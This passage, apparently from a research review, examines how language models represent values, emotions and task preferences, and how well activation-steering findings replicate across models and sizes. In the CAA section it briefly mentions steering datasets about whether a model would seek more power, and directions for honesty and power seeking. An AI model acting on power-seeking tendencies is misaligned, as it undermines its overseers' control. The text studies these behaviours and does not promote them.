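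The study gives another reason for centering. When the team subtracted each trained direction from the prompted direction for the same value, the ten differences were similar, with an average cosine of 0.48. Telling a model to hold a value apparently adds a common component that has little to do with the particular value, which the team attributes to a general tendency to follow instructions. Comparing prompted directions without removing this component would make all the values look more alike than they are.

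### Telling values apart

A model could also distinguish values without arranging them in a circle. *BACH-V* tests this with ten values of its own, such as curiosity, courage and patriotism. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 800 short passages for each value and score every token from 0 to 6 for relevance to that value. Half the passages were about sentences relevant to the value, and half were about irrelevant ones. They then trained a probe at each layer to predict these scores from the activations and kept the best one, usually from the middle layers.

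The probes were trained on abstract descriptions, but they also worked on stories and on reasoning about decisions. For example, a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary should activate the curiosity probe, even if it never mentions curiosity. In all six models, probes responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about other values. Their scores on the stories agreed well with ratings by three leading models.

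This makes it less likely that value directions only pick up the names of values, but it is evidence about the list of values, not about the circle. The comparisons between probes and texts could provide more evidence, because they show how strongly the curiosity probe responds to texts about courage or discipline. But these ten values have no agreed order, so the circle doesn't give a precise prediction about them. The six models are also too close in size to show much of a trend.

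### Structure in answers

If activations contain part of the human pattern, models' outputs might show it too. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* using a Q-sort, a method from psychology in which people sort statements by priority into columns of fixed size. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight statements at each extreme. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the team divided each ranking into the same columns.

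The team found three shared viewpoints in the human sorts and labeled them empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each statement's place in these viewpoints gave it a position in a three-dimensional space. The team built a similar space for each model from its ten repeated sorts and compared it with the human one. After the best possible rotation, the correlation between human and model positions was at most 0.37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The distances between statements had a rank correlation of at most 0.18. Newer models weren't reliably closer to people. At temperature 0, for instance, the correlation after rotation was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.19 for GPT-5.2.

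The human and model spaces measure different things, so this result is weak evidence against a human pattern. The human space comes from disagreements between 35 people, while a model's space comes from differences between repeated runs of one model. Those differences may be little more than random variation in its output, and we have no reason to expect random variation to follow human viewpoints. Because the method depends on differences between runs, the team couldn't compute a space for Qwen3 8B or 32B, each of which repeated its own sort exactly every time. The study therefore lost its clearest chance to compare two sizes. A fairer comparison would treat the twelve models as participants and test whether they disagree with each other along the same lines as people do.

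The rankings were also sensitive to wording. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the original and paraphrased prompts correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Rankings this unstable could give a low score even to a model whose values are arranged much like people's.

In a much larger questionnaire study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each with 625 different descriptions of the situation. They converted the answers into scores for the ten Schwartz values and compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people. Most models were at the edge of the human range or beyond it. The average distance from the human mean was 0.98 for the closed models in their main table and 0.75 for the open ones, compared with 0.53 between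 people. Most of the closed models were closest to a profile high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which describes about 10 percent of people.

These results don't contradict the evidence from activations, because they concern a model's priorities, which the circle leaves open.

The study also claims that values become more concentrated as models grow, but its numbers support this poorly. The closed models, which the team treats as larger and more capable, had a higher average spread in their answers (0.159) than the open ones (0.110). Within families, the spread fell with size in Qwen2.5, from 0.21 at 3 billion parameters to 0.07 at 14 billion, but rose in Hunyuan, from 0.11 at 4 billion to 0.18 at 7 billion.

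A researcher could use the same answers to test the circle properly by checking, for each model, whether descriptions of the situation that raise its benevolence score also raise its universalism score and lower its power score. With 625 descriptions and 106 models, this test would cover many more model sizes than any study of activations, and it would include closed models. However, some survey questions count toward several values, and values that share questions will rise and fall together automatically, just as two directions become more alike when they share arguments. The test would therefore have to use separate questions for each value.

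## Repeating a finding on other models

*Steering Geometry* compared 14 models from the start, but most findings about values begin with one model and then have to be repeated on others. Before repeating a finding, a researcher should decide what would count as the same result. The least demanding standard is that the effect has the same sign, so if immoral content lowers a rating in the first model, it should also lower it in the second. The researcher might also require an effect of similar size, or one that appears at a similar relative depth in the layers. The most demanding standard is causal and requires that changing the activations changes the output in the same way.

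Effect sizes measured in activations are hard to compare across models because activations have no common unit. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering toward happiness at similar strengths raised the activation for that emotion by 16 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 in Gemma 3 1B. The study attributes most of these differences to how strongly each model's activations cluster around a common direction. The nearly 500-fold ratio is therefore weak evidence about which model represents happiness more strongly, and correlations or shares of choices are safer to compare.

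### Moral judgments that affect other ratings

People can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether language models also keep moral value separate from grammatical quality and price.

They began with 17 sentences about actions that range from very immoral to very moral, such as selling fake cancer drugs or donating a kidney to a stranger. They made one set of 68 by writing four versions of each sentence, with progressively more grammatical errors. For a second set of 68, they kept the actions and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney example, a nurse wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Within each set, the morality of the action is independent of the grammar or the price. Neither set varies grammar and price together, so the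 study can't show whether those two affect each other.

Forty-one people rated each sentence in the grammar set for morality, and a separate group rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). The models then rated the same sentences, ten at a time, on one kind of value. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

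The table shows how closely each model's grammar and price ratings followed the human moral ratings, and how closely its price ratings followed real prices.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
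| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (closed) | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Every correlation with morality is positive, so both effects replicate in every model if we consider only the sign. But even if the 68 sentences were independent, a correlation below about 0.24 could easily be due to chance, and the threshold should probably be higher because the sentences describe only 17 actions. By that standard, the grammar effect is clear only in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma models. The price effect appears in more models, including both closed ones. Gemma 3 27B has a strong grammar effect and little price effect, while GPT-5.4 Nano has the reverse.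 Cho and colleagues suggest that models conflate these values partly because people use the word "good" for all of them, but in that case we would expect the two effects to occur together.

Model size doesn't predict either effect. Across all the models tested, the correlation with parameter count was 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price. Both effects were weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 model but stronger in the larger Qwen3 model.

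The price result has a weakness that the grammar result lacks, because Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices and never asked people to rate economic value. The models rated whole sentences, so a model might have included the kidney's value as well as the watch's, and people rating those sentences might do the same.

The team also looked for the overlap in activations. They computed directions for morality, grammar and price from differences in average activation, using 48 moral and 48 immoral actions for the morality direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75 at the layer where the overlap was greatest. For price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same reversal. A replication that tested only one layer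 could therefore find either a positive or a negative correlation for price.

To test for a causal effect, the team tried to remove the moral direction while the model rated grammar and price. If d is a direction of length 1 and x an activation, removal gives

x − (x · d)d

where x · d is the probe's output. With the earlier example of d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the probe gives 2, and removal changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), where the probe gives 0. This didn't reliably change the models' moral ratings, so the team subtracted twice as much. The activation becomes (−0.4, −2.2) and the probe gives −2, which reverses the moral content along that direction instead of removing it.

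In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, and ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals didn't change. The results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were similar, so the causal effect held in models from three companies. It is unclear why accuracy improved. If a model added some moral value to its price ratings, reversing the moral part would make it subtract the same amount, and the ratings would be just as inaccurate as before. Perhaps the reversal partly cancels moral information in other directions or layers.

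### Emotion directions in Claude and in open models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported one finding about how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 arranges emotions and another about how those emotions affect its preferences.

The team had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed the main patterns that also appear in neutral text. This left one direction per emotion. They then used principal component analysis to find the two axes along which these directions differ most. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with valence (how pleasant the emotion is) at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66.

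To measure preferences, the team had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, a chess rating that rises with each win. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the blissful direction to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile direction lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, directions that correlated more positively with preference also tended to raise scores more when added (correlation 0.85).

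Two studies repeated the first finding on open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, a model with public training data. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) used three sizes of Gemma 2.

| Model | Layer | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
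|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two-thirds deep | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Best of 40 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | Best of 31 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 base (2B, 9B, 27B) | Two-thirds deep | 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.58, 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 tuned (2B, 9B, 27B) | Two-thirds deep | 0.76, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.55, 0.58 |

The 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B doesn't show a closer match than Claude's 0.81, because Van der Ben and colleagues picked the best layer for each model and used a different set of human ratings and only nine stories per emotion. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In Apertus-8B, the correlation with valence was near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, it peaked before the middle, fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Testing Gemma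 at two-thirds depth alone would probably have counted as a failed replication.

That failure would have been misleading, because the similarities among the emotion directions stayed fairly stable through the layers where the correlation collapsed. The first axis is the one with the most variation, so it can reflect another property even while the model still distinguishes pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. It would be better to report the result for a layer chosen in advance along with the results for all layers.

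Hollowell fixed the layer in advance, and the correlation with valence hardly changed between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised it slightly at every size, whereas tuning nearly halved the Schwartz-circle score of Qwen3.5 9B. In the base models, the apparent rise in the arousal correlation with size, from 0.50 to 0.67, depends almost entirely on how the layer number is rounded. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, and using layer 18 instead of 17 raises that model's correlation to 0.66.

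One result was clearly different at 27 billion parameters. Hollowell checked which words each emotion direction would make more likely if the model used it to produce output. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical emotion's own name ranked in the top 4 percent of the vocabulary from the first layer. In the 27B models, it started near chance and reached that level only halfway through the layers. Only the two smaller models are distilled, so the difference could come from training as easily as from size.

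Because researchers can't copy a direction between models, Hollowell also fitted a rotation and rescaling that maps the 2B base model's emotion directions onto the 27B base model's. He fitted it on four-fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the directions for the rest. Every predicted direction was closest to the correct emotion's direction among all 171. This is strong evidence that the two models arrange emotions similarly, but much of the similarity may come from the stories. When the stories for the two models covered different topics, comparing word counts alone still matched about 88 percent of the emotions correctly.

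Sofroniew and colleagues consider the arrangement unsurprising and expect even a simple text-embedding model to show something similar. Hollowell's results support this, since directions built from Gemma 2's fixed list of numbers for each token, before any layer had run, had correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 with valence. Finding the same arrangement in another model is therefore weak evidence that emotions affect that model's preferences as they do in Claude.

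Hong (2026) tested that effect directly in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, using Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations with preference carried over well, with absolute values above 0.3 for 139 of the 171 emotions. The correlation for the hostile direction was −0.71, close to Claude's −0.74. But steering with emotions that correlated with higher preference tended to lower scores, and the correlation across 35 emotions was −0.96 instead of 0.85. Only 3 of the 35 shifted scores in the expected direction.

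Hong counts the −0.96 as a pass, because his criterion ignores the sign, and concludes that the causal structure is robust. But a reversed effect contradicts the original claim, so it should not count as a pass. The shifts were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, whereas "blissful" had raised Claude's by 212. Hong points out that Llama's scores span a range 3.6 times narrower, but that explains only part of the difference, because the shift was about 46 times smaller.

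Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which he says makes positive emotions suppress unsafe activities more than they promote helpful ones. But in an earlier, smaller run on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions, the effect had the expected sign for all ten emotions he steered. Safety training was the same in both runs, so it can't fully explain the reversal. The choice of layers may also matter. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic added each direction across several middle layers, while Hong added it at one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. The directions may be easy to read at that layer, but adding them there may be too late to influence the choice properly.

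### Task preferences and repeated runs

Other work looks for preferences directly rather than through emotions. In the research post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the author showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included math problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. The author fitted utilities to the choices, as in *Utility Engineering*, and trained a probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activations when it saw that task alone. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.82 on topics left out of training.

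The author repeated the preference measurement three times with different random seeds, and the new utilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. This shows that the method measures Gemma's choices reliably. It doesn't show what another model would choose, because every run used the same parameters, from the same training. Suppose an effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.20, and between runs on one model with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a researcher tests M models R times each, the standard error of her estimate of the average effect is

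√(0.20²/M + 0.05²/(M × R))

Four runs on one model give 0.20, and a hundred runs still give 0.20. One run on each of four models gives 0.10.

The probe result held on other models. The post reports a correlation of 0.92 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper that followed, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.94 for Qwen3.5-122B. Part of this accuracy comes from the content of the tasks, since harmful requests are easy to recognize and models tend to avoid them. But in both Gemma and Qwen, the probes did better than a probe trained on a separate model's summary of the task text.

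The causal result in Gemma did not replicate in Qwen. In Gemma, the team added the preference direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. From strong negative to strong positive steering, the share of trials in which Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1 percent to 99 percent. In Qwen, the largest change was 6 percentage points, and much stronger steering didn't help, although the probe was slightly more accurate there than in Gemma.

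Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mixture-of-experts design may weaken steering, and they describe the test as a pilot. It used only ten pairs of tasks, but that should be enough to notice an effect as large as Gemma's. The choice of layers is a bigger problem. In Gemma, steering worked best between 27 and 42 percent of the way through the model. In Qwen, the team tried layers at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 percent, which skips that range. This could matter a lot, because the original post on Gemma used a direction from halfway through the model and shifted choices between closely matched tasks by only about 17 percentage points. The Qwen test therefore failed to find the effect but did not rule it out, and the obvious next test is to try the missing layers.

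Even in Gemma, the direction isn't necessary for choosing. When the team removed it, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same. A replication of a causal effect should therefore specify the intervention, because adding a direction and removing it can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

### What outsiders can't check in closed models

Outsiders can repeat the parts of the Claude study that need only text. They can ask Claude which activities it prefers. They can also generate new stories, as Hollowell did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic hadn't released the originals. But outsiders can't recompute the correlation of 0.81, look at other layers, steer the model or compare it with its base version. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many layers the model has, so they don't know exactly which layer "two-thirds" refers to.

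Cho and colleagues found entangled values in text-embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, and suggest that the closed chat models, whose activations are unavailable, may have the same internal overlap. But the embedding models are separate products and may represent values differently, so the finding doesn't settle whether values are entangled in the chat models.

Closed weights also make failed replications hard to interpret. The reversed sign in Llama could come from the model's size, its training or the way Hong steered it. Running his procedure on Claude would help separate these explanations, but only Anthropic can do that.

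## Steering values in larger models

Hong's reversed result in Llama and the weak pilot result in Qwen may both come from the layers the researchers chose. A poor choice of layer, or of another setting in the experiment, can make a large model look hard to steer when it isn't.

### The CAA procedure

CAA steers with the average activation difference v between paired texts that do and don't express a value. The researcher adds v to the activation x at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

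x′ = x + αv

A positive α steers toward the value and a negative one steers away from it.

The pairs of texts often come from multiple-choice questions. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as whether more power would help the model achieve its objectives. One text in each pair ended with the letter of the power-seeking answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. If each letter marks the power-seeking answer about half the time, averaging over the pairs cancels out the effect of the letters. Using more than about 80 to 100 pairs made little difference.

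Changing the format of the prompt pairs can change the steering direction a lot without changing how well it works. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions for 36 behaviors from seven prompt formats, which differed, for example, in whether they included an instruction or five solved examples. Two directions for the same behavior could be almost at right angles, with a cosine as low as 0.07, yet all the formats steered about equally well on average. Several directions can therefore steer the same behavior, and one that works is not necessarily the one the model normally uses.

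Researchers can choose a layer by searching systematically. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) did this for seven behaviors in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trying every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then testing the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Searching is safer than copying a relative depth from another study because the best depth varies. Hao and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 15 in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 in Llama 3 70B, about 47 and 36 percent of the way through. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that for factual answers, such as the name of a city, only late layers worked in Gemma 2 2B and the middle layer had no effect.

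The strength α means little on its own, because directions and activations differ in length between layers and models. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector as a share of the typical activation's length:

relative strength = |α| × length of v / average length of x

If v has length 3 and activations have an average length of 40, α = 2 gives 6/40, or 15 percent. We can also compare the push with the change that occurs naturally. In CAA, α = 1 adds exactly the average difference between the two kinds of text. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made this comparison for a related method that steers a model toward a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At natural length they had almost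 no effect. If steering toward a value needs a push that large, we can learn little from its success about how the model expresses the value when nobody intervenes.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviors and found that expression of a trait rises and then falls as steering strength increases. At very high strengths, models write gibberish. A study that uses a single strength may therefore measure one model near its peak and another well below it.

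### Controls for unrelated effects

A large enough push in any direction can change a model's answers, so researchers have to repeat the experiment with equally long directions unrelated to the value. Raj used random directions, directions computed after shuffling the labels within the pairs, and a third set that changed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the value directions did. The value directions worked much better than any of these controls.

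Random directions alone are too weak a control for whether steering is specific. Shih and colleagues measured effects on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at all remaining layers. In Llama, the right task vector scored 0.82, and no other vector of the same length that they tested scored above 0.09. In Qwen, a vector for a different task scored at least 0.61, higher than the right vector's 0.54. A random vector scored only 0.18, so that control alone would have made the effect look specific to the task. For values, the corresponding control is the direction for another value. If the power direction makes advice as benevolent as the benevolence direction does, the steering isn't specific to benevolence.

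The researcher also needs to check whether steering weakens the model's other abilities. Raj allowed accuracy on three general benchmarks to fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, chose the most effective steering strength within each limit, and then tested that setting on new questions without further adjustment. On these questions, 37.5 percent of settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7 percent for the 3-point limit and 76.8 percent for the 5-point limit.

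The lowest figure is partly due to a strict statistical test, which required the lower end of a 95 percent interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 6 percent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The average change is zero, but the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the interval extends down to about −1.2 points and the setting fails. A limit of 3 points is therefore more informative with benchmarks of this size. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover.

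### The effect of model size

The best-known evidence that steering weakens with size comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They applied CAA to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about a single behavior, and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model:

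effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives these values:

- At 7 billion parameters, 0.081 + 0.127 = 0.208.
- At 13 billion, 0.081 + 0.010 = 0.091.
- At 70 billion, the second term is practically zero, which leaves 0.081.

The curve has three constants and was fitted to three models, so there are no further results to test it against. A curve of this shape can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off. Outside the range of the data, it gives effects greater than 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, which is impossible if the effect is a change in the probability of an answer. The results show only that the 7-billion-parameter model was easier to steer than the other two. About 92 percent of the fitted decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so this could as easily be a peculiarity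 of the smallest model as a trend.

Hao and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the Llama 2 study, found no such decline between Llama 3 8B and 70B. They varied the steering strength from −10 to 10 and averaged the results over behaviors that included personality traits, honesty and power seeking. The effect reached the same peak in both models, at a strength of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. The two curves had a similar shape, but the larger model needed stronger steering to produce the same effect.

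This may explain the earlier result, because Ali and colleagues searched over layers but not over strengths. If larger models need a larger α to reach the same peak, they will seem harder to steer whenever a study uses the same α for every size. The two studies used different behaviors and model generations, and neither reports relative strength, so this explanation is only plausible. Plotting the effect in each model against relative strength instead of α would be an easy way to check it.

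It is unclear whether larger models also lose less capability when steered. Hao and colleagues conclude that they do, because the coherence of the 70B model's writing fell more slowly as strength increased. But Llama 3 70B judged the coherence, and it may favor text from its own steered version. Their MMLU results suggest the opposite. At a strength of 2, with directions made from 89 pairs, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7 percent relative to its baseline, while the 70B model's fell by 8.4 percent, even though steering the 70B model peaked at a much higher strength.

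Among smaller models, steering seems to get easier with size. Billa tested Pythia models, a family trained on the same text at every size, on 23 pairs of simple concepts. The number of pairs that counted as steerable rose from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, and was still 9 at 6.9 billion. Steering raised the probability of the target word by an average of 1.1 percentage points in the smallest model and 3.7 in the largest.

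"Steerable" here means that a layer's activations already pointed to the correct next word in more than a tenth of the prompts, not that steering worked. The concepts are factual ones with one-word answers, so a small model may fail because it has not learned the fact. Something similar could happen with values. A model that can't tell benevolence from universalism can't have separate directions for them, but once it can tell them apart, making it larger may not help. The rise in Pythia and the flat peak in Llama 3 are consistent with steerability that improves among small models and then levels off.

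Billa also found that the same measure, taken in Qwen2.5 1.5B, predicted which concepts could be steered in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. If this also held for values, a test on a small model could show which ones are worth trying to steer in a larger one. It may not, because a value has no single correct next word to look for.

There is little evidence from models above 70 billion parameters, and it concerns emotions and preferences more than named values. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, and Gilg and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5-122B was only a pilot. To test the effect of size fairly, researchers would need to steer models of different sizes from one family toward the same values, search for the best layer and strength in each, and compare the largest effects they can get without exceeding a set loss of capability.

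### Reliability

Steering can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that steering weakened Llama 2 7B Chat's preference for the intended answer on 29 to 43 percent of test questions, depending on the prompt format used to make the steering direction. The share varied even more between behaviors, from 3 percent for the easiest to steer to 50 percent for the hardest.

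If the effects are roughly normally distributed and a third of them fall below zero, their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their average, so the average predicts little about the effect on any one question. A movement in the wrong direction may be too small to change the answer, so these percentages overstate how often a user would notice. But a company that steered its chatbot toward benevolence could be making some of its advice less benevolent, and the average would not show it.

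Researchers may be able to predict which values will respond well to steering. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between the texts in each pair pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of text were well separated along the average direction. Both can be computed before steering. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that measures of separation did not predict success.

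The choice of behaviors may explain the disagreement. The 36 behaviors all involved choosing between two answers, and the directions came from activations at the answer, so the predictor and the outcome were closely related. The 50 behaviors included writing styles and impersonations of public figures, where good separation between training texts may have less to do with what the model writes. Until someone tests both sets with the same method, good separation can help identify directions to try, but it isn't enough to show that they will work.

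Steering is also more reliable on the kind of question used to find the steering direction. In Raj's study, effects on new questions of the same type closely followed those on the tuning questions (rank correlation 0.945), but they carried over unevenly to free writing. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions that resembled ordinary requests, such as whether leaders should centralize decisions in a crisis. Steering did not clearly change the answers of either the 8B or the 70B model to these questions.

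The larger model was not much more consistent across behaviors either. The standard deviation of the peak effect across behaviors was 10.1 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 9.5 at 70 billion. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, so we don't know whether the share of answers that move the wrong way falls with size.

### Side effects on other values

Steering toward benevolence will probably change other values too, and the Schwartz circle predicts how. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this prediction in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered toward each of 20 values and recorded how much more often the model chose answers that expressed each of the other 19, which gives 380 side effects. Some steering directions raise almost every value, and some values rise almost regardless of the direction, so the team subtracted the average change for each direction and for each measured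 value. They then multiplied each remaining change by the cosine of the angle between the two values on the circle and averaged the results to get a score. The score increases when steering toward a value raises its neighbors or lowers its opposites.

CAA and other methods whose directions matched the circle scored well, while methods that optimize directions for behavior scored near zero. The match with the circle predicted side effects slightly better than the gain on the steered value did. Its rank correlation was 0.06 higher on this score and 0.18 higher on another that uses broad groups of values. With seven methods and two models, there are only 14 points, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

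The measurements of individual side effects are also noisy. The team held back a tenth of the 200 pairs for each value for testing, so each of the 380 measurements apparently comes from about 20 questions. Overlap between value labels could inflate the result, since an argument used to make the benevolence direction may reappear in the test for universalism. Because the comparison is between methods, it doesn't show whether side effects become more predictable in larger models.

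Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about similarity in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, concision and spotting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each direction that reliably changed the behavior it targeted, they generated responses at five strengths, and another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical one changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

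The cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that side effects often aren't mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. Cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two values is steered, so it can't correctly predict both effects in those cases.

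Both findings can hold because Abootorabi and colleagues looked for an overall pattern, while Ong and colleagues tried to predict particular side effects. Explaining 23 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, which is enough to produce a clear pattern across hundreds of pairs. But if both quantities are roughly normal, a correlation of that size predicts the right sign for only about 66 percent of individual pairs.

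The circle score also hides effects that aren't mutual. Suppose that, after subtracting the averages, steering toward benevolence raises universalism by 6 points, but steering toward universalism lowers benevolence by 2. The two values are neighbors, so the pair contributes 0.95 × (6 − 2) = 3.8 to the total and counts in favor of the circle, even though one effect has the wrong sign.

Subtracting the averages probably matters too. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behavior they measured, and the circle score removes this kind of difference. Their behaviors also lack a theory that arranges them as neighbors and opposites. About 64 percent of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which responses became either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. Raj likewise found, with seven behaviors, that similarity predicted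 side effects significantly but weakly. A good way to settle the matter would be to check, in the 380 effects among values, how often the two effects in a pair have opposite signs.

Ong and colleagues also developed a better forecast that requires no steering. They record activations while the model writes ordinary responses, then fit a linear map from the layer where they would add a steering direction to a later layer. They train a probe for each behavior at the later layer. To forecast a side effect, they pass the steering direction for one behavior through the map and apply the other behavior's probe to the result. Because the two behaviors play different roles in the calculation, the method can give different forecasts for the two effects in a pair.

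For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. It needed at most about 2,000 ordinary responses per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it is wrong about a quarter of the time, which is too often for it to replace testing.

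Each direction had about 22 significant side effects in Gemma 3 4B and 32 in the 12B version. The team could steer the two models over different ranges of strength before the text became incoherent, so the higher count doesn't show that side effects increase with size.

### Steering several values at once

People rarely want a model to express only one value. Someone might want advice that gives most weight to fairness and some to tradition, but such a mixture is hard to control because steering one value can also shift others. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the part of this spillover that comes from similarity between the values' steering directions.

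Suppose the directions for two values each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, for example (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Adding the direction for the first value moves the activation by 1 along that direction, but also by 0.8 along the second. To prevent this, the method puts all the similarities in a table G, called the Gram matrix, and converts the desired movements w into strengths:

α = G⁻¹w

For w = (1, 0), the strengths are 2.78 for the first direction and −2.22 for the second. Together they add the vector (1, −1.33), which moves the activation by 1 along the first direction and by 0 along the second. But this vector is 1.67 times as long as the original, and at a cosine of 0.95 it would be 3.2 times as long. If the total length has to stay within about 15 percent of the activation's length, as in this study, the corrected push toward the desired value is weaker.

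The team tested the method on questions about climate change, with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. A language model judged whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized each value more. The table shows the net effect in percentage points, which is the steered answer's win rate on the intended value minus its average win rate on the other three.

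| Model | How the team found the directions | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
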